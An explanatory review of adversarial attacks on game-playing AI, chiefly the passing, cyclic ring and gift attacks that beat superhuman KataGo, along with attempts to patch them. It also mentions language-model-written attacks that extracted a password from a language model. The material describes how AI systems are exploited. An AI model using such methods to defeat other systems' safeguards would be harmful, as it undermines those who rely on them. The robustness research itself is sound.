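In experiments by Czempin and Gleave, training against many different opponents made victims harder to exploit, as measured by the number of training steps a new adversary needed to exploit each finished victim. Timbers and colleagues recommended this kind of measure for distinguishing obscure weaknesses from obvious ones. An attacker with enough time may still succeed, however. The defender also has to do more training, because a population of $n$ opponents means training $n+1$ agents in all.

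Both test environments were low-dimensional, meaning a few numbers described each situation. The humanoid victim agents in Gleave and colleagues' experiments observed far more about their opponents. The experiment supports the idea that variety helps, but it does not show how large a population of opponents a complicated game would need.

### DeepNash and learning without a league

A developer can also aim for an equilibrium without keeping a collection of opponents. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with DeepNash, a program for a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. DeepNash learns by self-play, but with a modified reward that discourages sudden changes of strategy:

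$$r-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)}+\eta\ln\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_{\text{reg}}(b)} .$$

Here $r$ is the player's ordinary reward, $a$ and $\pi$ are its action and policy, and $b$ and $\sigma$ are the opponent's. The policies marked "reg" are fixed reference policies, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent chooses an action more often than its own reference policy does. The modified game is still zero-sum. Training continues until both policies settle. They then become the new reference policies, and the process repeats.

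The crosswind game with payoff $xy$ shows why this prevents circling. Suppose the agent loses a penalty of $\tfrac12(x-x_{\text{reg}})^2$ to the adversary, and the adversary loses a penalty of $\tfrac12(y-y_{\text{reg}})^2$ to the agent. These penalties are simpler than DeepNash's but have a similar effect. With reference values $x=1$ and $y=0$, small gradient steps settle at $x=0.5$, $y=-0.5$. If that point becomes the new reference, they settle at $x=0$, $y=-0.5$. Each round reduces the distance from the equilibrium by about 29%, whereas ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards.

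DeepNash won 84% of its 50 ranked games against people on an online Stratego platform, and more than 97% of its games against each existing Stratego program it played. Those results measure strength against ordinary opponents, not exploitability, which cannot be calculated exactly because Stratego's game tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes. KataGo also had an excellent record before anyone trained an adversary against it.

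Researchers have since compared training methods by measuring exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information. Across more than 7,000 training runs, deep-learning methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did no better than generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Training with a population is therefore not always worthwhile. The result may not carry over to StarCraft II, where strategies are much harder to discover and adding exploiters clearly improved the league.

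### Adversaries that sabotage their own team

In a cooperative game, an adversary that refuses to cooperate undermines both training and testing. Suppose two partners each earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, but one partner can also wreck the task, in which case both lose 1. An adversary trained to lower its partner's reward will always wreck the task, and the partner learns nothing because no response helps.

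*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* requires the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. Sabotaging the task is never a best response, so the adversary can only choose actions that would suit some other partner. The agent then learns to choose between its two actions at random, which earns 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

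To enforce this rule, the method gives each adversary a "manipulator", a separate policy that it practises with. The adversary learns only to increase its own reward, mainly by playing with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in ways that steer the adversary towards habits that cause trouble for the agent under test. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, an earlier method tried to produce varied policies by rewarding pairs that worked well together but badly with others. In one small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their usual partners and 1.25 with others, but they got the low scores by standing in front of the plates, not by using a different strategy. With manipulators, agents scored 240 in both cases, because this kitchen had hardly any incompatible strategies.

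Training with manipulators also improved robustness in a coin-collecting game. An agent trained by self-play earned 0.98 with its usual partner, but only 0.16 with a partner chosen because it could work well with another agent but not with this one. An agent trained with manipulators against partners of that kind earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack. The self-play agent still earned 0.96 under a different attack, so testing with only one attack could have missed its weakness.

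There is no proof that the adversaries the method trains will be truly rational. The version that trains a varied population took about six times as long as self-play.

### Varying the environment as well as the opponent

A population of opponents may still leave an agent unprepared if every game takes place on the same map. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects opponents and environments together. It looks for combinations with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best return it could have earned there. Impossible tasks and tasks the agent has already mastered both score low, as they do under the adversary's reward in the Stackelberg method.

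The hardest combination of opponent and environment may not include the opponent that is hardest on average. Suppose an aggressive opponent causes a regret of 5 in each of three mazes, while a long-range shooter causes 9 in the most open maze and 0 in the other two. Choosing the opponent and the maze separately, each by its average regret, pairs the aggressive opponent with the open maze. That gives a regret of 5, although the shooter would cause 9 in the same maze. MAESTRO therefore keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each opponent in its population.

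Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. As training continued, the mazes gained more walls and the racetracks more sharp turns. The tests used mazes designed by people and Formula 1 circuits that the agents had not seen in training.

Another method in the thesis, MADRID, searches for situations in which a trained agent plays badly. The thesis applies it to TiZero, a strong program for a simulated football game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 zones and, for each of several reference policies, stores a difficult situation with the ball in each zone. It then repeatedly makes a small change to a stored situation and keeps the new version if it increases TiZero's regret relative to the reference policy. The search found many situations that TiZero handled poorly, including some involving the offside rule.

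MADRID needs only a reference policy that does better than TiZero in a particular situation, not a new opponent that is better overall. But it cannot reveal a mistake that all the reference policies share. It also starts games from situations it has constructed, some of which a real opponent might not be able to create.

### Strategies written by language models

Reinforcement learning usually changes a policy in small steps, so an exploiter may never reach a very different strategy. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) instead had a language model write each policy as a program. The model can then change strategy in a single step, for example from following a fixed escape route to predicting the pursuer's path.

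Researchers tested this in a game of tag between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn at will. GPT-4o was given earlier programs and their scores and wrote new ones, up to 250 for each side. In the most successful version, called Quality-Diversity Self-Play, GPT-4o compared each program with the most similar ones in the collection to judge whether it was new. Programs judged to be new joined the collection, and any other program had to outperform its nearest neighbour to replace it.

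The collection included programs based on tree search, evolutionary algorithms and statistical tracking. Its best pursuer matched or beat the human-designed pursuers, and its best evader matched the strongest human-designed one. In another experiment, the same approach produced attacks that tricked a language model into revealing a password, and then defences that stopped those attacks.

Language models could reduce the central problem with populations by suggesting strategies that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to find. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses language models to generate policies for games with several agents. But their suggestions depend on what they have learned. In tag, GPT-4o wrote a strong pursuer even when it received no scores, probably because textbooks and public code already describe suitable algorithms. It may have much more difficulty finding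 an exploit that nobody has written about.

The tag tournament also included only programs from these experiments and a few human designs. Dharna and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the winning programs, so their varied collection is evidence of a wider search but not yet of lower exploitability.

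## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

Go is a harder test for an attacker than the simulated robot games, because the adversary can only place stones or pass, and its victims play better than any professional. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It had learned by self-play, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 without anyone reporting the weaknesses described here.

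### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and leaves the other eye open. A group that its owner cannot save is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

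Two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but programs need a mechanical rule. Wang and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their colour. Empty points in a region that touches both colours score for neither player. White gets 6.5 points for moving second. KataGo's version of these rules removes dead stones automatically only if the stones around them could survive any number of unanswered moves.

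### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). A tree search then tests the suggested moves by playing them out. At each position it follows the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)},$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, it follows the move that looks best for the opponent.

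Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $N=100$. Move A has a value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 80 examined positions, which gives a score of about 0.66. Move B has a lower value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, but with 15 examined positions it scores about 0.69, so the search examines B next. When the search ends, KataGo generally plays the move it has examined most. During self-play, the network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games.

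Visits measure how much the program searches before each move. They include positions left over from the previous turn's search, so a program that keeps 500 old positions and examines 1,000 new ones has 1,500 visits (Pascutto, 2018, *Difference between -visits and -playouts*). With one visit, KataGo plays directly from its network, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits and is far beyond any human at 4,096.

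### Training against a frozen KataGo

The researchers had grey-box access to KataGo's network and trained their adversary as follows:

1. Give the adversary a small network with random weights. It needed about 2% as much computation per position as KataGo's.
2. Play games between the adversary and a fixed version of KataGo.
3. Update the adversary's network using only the turns on which the adversary moved. Learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.
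4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace KataGo with a stronger version and continue.

Like Timbers and colleagues, the researchers made the victim stronger in stages. They started with an early version of KataGo from its published training history, moved on to later versions, and then increased the number of visits. They advanced to the next stage when the adversary's win rate reached 50%, or 75% once KataGo was searching.

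The adversary also used a modified tree search. It chose its own moves with the usual formula, but sampled KataGo's replies from the move probabilities of KataGo's network. This helps when a trap has an obvious answer. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the answer, so it stops exploring the trap. If KataGo's network gives the answer only a 5% probability, the modified search mostly explores lines in which the trap works.

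The network's first choice exactly predicts KataGo's move when KataGo plays without search, but makes KataGo seem weaker than it is with search. The researchers examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four of them, it could have captured the decisive group at once or on its next turn, but didn't. In some of these four, its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. Simulating KataGo's full search fixes this, but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

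### The passing trick

The first successful adversary took one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board and scattered a few weak stones there. It then passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game before KataGo had captured those stones.

Suppose each side has 45 stones on the board. Black, the adversary, also encloses 50 empty points in its corner and scores 95. The other 221 empty points touch both White's stones and ten stray black stones, so they count for neither side, and White scores 51.5. If White had captured those ten stones before the game ended, it would have won 282.5 to 85.

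This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training computation. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After playing its last stone, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, although one pass would end the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

Some Go players objected that this was a scoring technicality, since KataGo would have won under human rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) replied in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. KataGo had also trained under the rules used in the test, and its optional settings for passing politely against humans were off. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one critic withdrew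 the objection after checking the rules. Another participant argued that the network is only meant to suggest moves, and that a little search corrects the mistake.

The evidence suggests that the network had made a real error, but that the trick was little threat to anyone using KataGo normally. An early version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate above 80% when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. When the researchers repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches, the rate was only 15% at 8 visits. Simulating KataGo's search raised it to 88%, but at 16 visits that method won only 8% of games.

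The trick stopped working once a hard-coded rule forbade KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses their stones, so the right move is to pass. The rule forced KataGo to play instead, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

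### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. It learned a different strategy, which has four stages:

1. Build a small group, apparently dead, in an area that KataGo controls.
2. Let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones join up into a ring, called a cyclic group.
3. Slowly surround the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. Fill the ring's last liberties and capture it.

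In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% by move 9. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In another game, its estimate went from over 99% to under 1% and back shortly before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network misjudges such groups because they loop back on themselves and are very rare in normal games.

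The table gives the adversary's win rates. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits | Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

The attack also worked against the original version, so it didn't depend on side effects of the patch. The last figure is less certain because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, since 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

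Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of the estimated minimum of 15,881 used to train KataGo. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but many of those games required a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

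### Why more search did not save KataGo

More search does help. An expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

However, the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond those positions, the network still rates the ring as safe and the search passes on the error. The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. The ring was beyond saving an average of about 6.4 moves before its capture in a sample of 25 wins by an earlier version against KataGo at low search, and 8.4 moves before in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at 10 million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

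### Beginners beat the adversary

The cyclic adversary played Go badly, so its wins over KataGo reveal more about robustness than wins by a stronger player would. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public during a month on the online server KGS, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

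The test against humans was limited because the adversary's search assumed they would reply like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. This cycle includes a program far above human level, although Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture of Go suggests that such cycles become rarer as skill increases.

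### A human carries out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used the cyclic attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the one loss, Pelrine still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

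Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. The weakness must therefore cover a broad class of positions, because a person could not have adapted the attack to new games and opponents if it depended on an exact sequence of moves.

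### Other Go programs

The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally win no games. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

The other programs seem to share KataGo's weakness with rings, despite the low rates. In a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged ring-shaped groups in test positions. An experienced player, in a discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, suggested that the rates were low because the adversary had memorised particular ways of setting up the ring against KataGo. Pelrine's wins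 over Leela Zero fit this explanation, since a person can adjust the set-up to a different opponent.

### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if a strong human can beat it repeatedly. One commenter objected that the real winner was the program that found the exploit, which used a substantial fraction of the computation that went into training KataGo. The writer replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that it doesn't matter where a player's knowledge comes from. Pelrine still had to understand the idea and apply it alone at the board.

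That reply is persuasive about who won the games, but the contest was also lopsided because KataGo's network stayed fixed. It could lose to the same strategy in every game, whereas a human champion would probably become suspicious after the first loss.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, another co-author of the attack, now prefers "typically superhuman". This wording fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no. KataGo's ratings measure its results against ordinary opponents, which the attack does not change, but they don't measure how exploitable it is. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against this adversary, at least 47 percentage points below the win rate that equilibrium play would guarantee a player who alternated colours.

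## Did training on the known exploits repair the Go programs?

A novice can learn from a short explanation to stop the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo's developers had reason to hope that the program could learn this from examples, because early versions had also misplayed the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training games by hand.

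Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined two ways of training against the attack: the KataGo project's own patch, and a longer contest in which the researchers trained a KataGo network and an adversary in turn. Both methods produced networks that stopped the original adversary but lost to new ones.

### KataGo's patch

From December 2022, David Wu had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other forms of the ring. For comparison, KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions of all kinds.

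KataGo then played both sides from these positions. One side could win by capturing the ring and the other by saving it, and the network learned from the results.

Training on the known exploits worked against the adversary it was meant to stop. That adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but by December 2023 the adversary no longer won.

New adversaries then beat the patched networks. The researchers made them by training an earlier adversary further against a frozen copy of a patched network. The table shows the computation used to train each adversary, including the training of the adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

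| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no patch) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
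| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues carried out the first two tests. They estimate that training the original adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The networks of December 2023 and May 2024 are superhuman from about 64 visits, so these adversaries were beating superhuman players.

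The continuous adversary got its name because the researchers kept switching its opponent to the newest KataGo network over several months. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied more. The researchers suspect that the patch blocked many versions of the attack, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower one.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the continuous and gift attacks to the training games. This worked faster than the first patch. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

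The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The adversary learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. It was still improving when they stopped, so a longer run might have done better. The same adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, so the earlier test had understated that network's weakness.

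At 4,096 visits, the best adversary's win rate rose from 47% to 65% and then 75% as the patching continued. Each figure comes from a different adversary with a different training history, so the rise doesn't mean that the patch made KataGo weaker.

People can carry out the new cyclic attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier beaten KataGo with the original attack, studied the adversaries' games and played the December 2023 network without computer help. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying the continuous adversary at 512 visits. In the winning game, which the project page *Positional adversarial training* goes through move by move, Pelrine's last threat to the ring was also a valuable capture, and this may have hidden the danger. Copying the big ring was easier and worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

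### The gift attack

The gift adversary exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues began training it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack.

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose White has a single stone inside Black's area. White adds a second stone next to it, and Black captures both by playing one stone. The rule stops White from capturing that stone immediately, because doing so would return the board to its position before White added the second stone. White must first play somewhere else, which gives Black a free turn.

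In the attack, KataGo plays White. The adversary has a group with only one eye, which would normally die. KataGo adds the second stone for no good reason. The adversary captures both stones and uses its free turn to make a second eye, which saves the whole group.

In one game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. The gift at move 344 revived one of the adversary's groups, and another at move 366 decided the game.

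KataGo's mistake is strange because it trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would gain nothing even without those rules.

Deeper search largely prevents the gift attack. The adversary's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits, because the damage comes only a few moves after the gift and a search of that part of the board reveals it. In a cyclic attack, the damage can come much later. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack when the program searched with one visit, but failed when it used 256 or 512.

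### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add positions by hand only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this cycle and used a much larger share of adversarial games. Starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the adversary stops rising.
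2. Train the adversary further against a frozen copy of the new KataGo network, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on computation.

The self-play games were meant to preserve KataGo's general skill. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the 18% of games played against the adversary supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

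In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because games from all previous rounds remained in its training data. With only 4 visits, it stayed vulnerable throughout. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

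The adversary from round 9 beat all nine KataGo networks, even at high numbers of visits. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, so the method might have looked successful if the experiment had ended after eight rounds. Their failures were weak evidence of robustness, because these earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

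The table shows how the final KataGo network did against the round-nine adversary and two others that the researchers trained separately.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Round nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

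The 26% covers the original adversary and all nine rounds of adversary training. The ninth round took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the computation behind the final network. However, the round-nine adversary had trained against every intermediate network, which an outside attacker could not normally do. The researchers therefore trained the atari and stalling adversaries without access to those networks.

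The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary, before the discovery of the cyclic attack, and still ended up attacking a ring. This ring includes "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect by playing the other.

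In a game on the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary spent more than 100 moves enclosing such a ring and then threatened to split the joints. KataGo filled the gaps one by one, and each reply used up one of the ring's liberties. The adversary then captured the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves and later builds a fairly conventional ring. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could win at once by passing in reply, because White gets points for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. With that setting off, the adversary's attack as Black fails. The researchers expect that training an adversary with the setting off would have produced another cyclic attack.

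The low win rates at 4,096 visits do not show that the final network is safe when it searches more. Both separately trained adversaries stopped improving, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The round-nine adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so such strategies still exist, though they may have become harder to find without the intermediate networks.

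After nine rounds of training, the program also still shared a weakness with KataGo's own patched network from December 2023. The round-nine adversary won 36% of games against that network at 4,096 visits without any further training.

This defence weakened the program in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits on each side, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final network. The final network was rated about 107 points lower but was still far stronger than any human.

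### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define human robustness as never losing through a mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. They imagine an observer who knows when the program is about to go wrong and hands the decision to such a person. The program falls short of this standard if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Without the observer, the person would have to predict the program's failures to know when to step in.

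All the repaired networks fail this test. An amateur would capture the group inside the ring or keep the two stones instead of offering them. Against the atari adversary, an amateur would capture a stone instead of filling the ring's own liberties.

Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a program $\pi$ and a tolerance $p$, it is

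$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}\left\{\text{training computation of }\sigma \;:\; P(\sigma\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\right\},$$

where the adversary $\sigma$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. With $p=0.5$, the answer can never exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because a copy of $\pi$ wins half the games. Experiments can only give an upper limit.

At 4,096 visits, the repairs moderately increased the compute needed for a successful attack. The adversaries that beat the repaired networks most of the time took between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days to train, about 1.7 to 3.3 times as many as the original adversary, and won less often than it did. But KataGo's own training compute had also grown, so training an adversary against the patched May 2024 network took 9% as much compute as training KataGo, compared with 10% before the patch.

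*Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, says that new attacks take more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true when KataGo searches deeply, but at 256 visits the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against the final network after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the unpatched network. Attackers can also save most of this computation by starting from an existing adversary. The big ring attack took 293 GPU-days this way.

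Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more before each move. The researchers compare this rate with the rate against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If the program improves more slowly against the adversary, extra search does little to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

None of the repaired networks passed this comparison against its strongest adversary, although they did well against the gift and atari adversaries. But search seems to help them more than it helped the unpatched KataGo, which lost 72% of games to the original adversary at 10 million visits. The December 2023 network lost at most 35% at 65,536 visits, the network from the nine rounds lost 42%, and the May 2024 network lost 56%. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different adversaries,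 but they are the clearest sign that training on known exploits helped somewhat.

### Newer networks and a human win in 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers started releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the attack software did not yet support them. In the summer of 2026, the developers released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the strongest of them makes fewer errors in complicated fights. This suggests better ordinary play, but testing whether the network is still vulnerable to rings would require training a new adversary against it.

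In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). KataGo gave Shin a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

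After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin won by 4.5 points and then by 11.5, so KataGo made up part of the handicap both times. Shin is not known to have used the cyclic attack or any other exploit. In the second game, Shin planned to protect the early lead and opened with the Flying Dagger, which settles a large area early and leaves an opponent less room to catch up. The match is therefore better evidence of KataGo's strength in ordinary play than of its exploitability.

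## Why did the Go repairs not generalise?

The repaired Go programs stopped the attacks they had trained against, but most of the new attacks that beat them were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues point out that the differences are subtle to people, who would find no variation much harder to defend against than another. Proposed explanations for the networks' failure include the games they learn from and the way they process the board. Finding attacks also took a lot of computation, which limited how many the programs could practise against.

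### Too many kinds of ring

David Wu's explanation begins with the rarity of large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason. In the discussion of an essay first titled *Go has been un-solved*, he estimated that they appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A network that misjudges such rings loses very little in self-play, so training hardly corrects the error.

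Adding examples does not solve the problem because rings vary in many ways. A ring can be large or small, and can have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may also be in a race with a group outside it, and every group involved has its own number of liberties. Seven such features with three possible values each would give $3^7=2{,}187$ kinds of ring, before counting their positions on the board.

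Ordinary fights vary as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn most kinds. Wu believes too little of this learning carries over to rings. An adversary may find one or two of the remaining weaknesses more or less by chance, and once it wins, its training puts little pressure on it to find others.

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges most of the positions it used to misjudge. Rare combinations of features still mislead it, and Wu considers the underlying research problem unsolved.

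The nine rounds of attack and defence test Wu's argument. About a tenth of the training data came from games against adversaries, all of which attacked rings, so rings as a class were no longer rare. The final network still lost to new variations. Wu's argument can account for this only if a network has to learn many kinds of ring almost separately, whereas a person can apply one explanation to all of them. Rarity can therefore explain how the weakness arose, but the weakness persisted partly because the networks generalise poorly from one ring to another.

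### The gift attack has a different cause

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and the superko rule stops it from recapturing. Wu attributes the mistake to a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which affects both the network's choice of move and its estimate of who will win.

The shape of stones involved is fairly common in real games, where it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. When Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input, the network's predictions for the gift positions stayed the same. Wu's best guess is that the network generalised too broadly from the usual case and never learned the exception.

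Rarity is part of this explanation too, but here the network has many examples of a similar shape, and nearly all of them lead it to the wrong conclusion. The mistake also occurs in a much narrower range of positions than the errors with rings.

### Counting round a ring

Wu also proposed a mechanism for the errors with rings. KataGo's networks were convolutional until 2026. In a convolutional layer, each point on the board receives information only from itself and its immediate neighbours, so information from further away has to pass from point to point over many layers.

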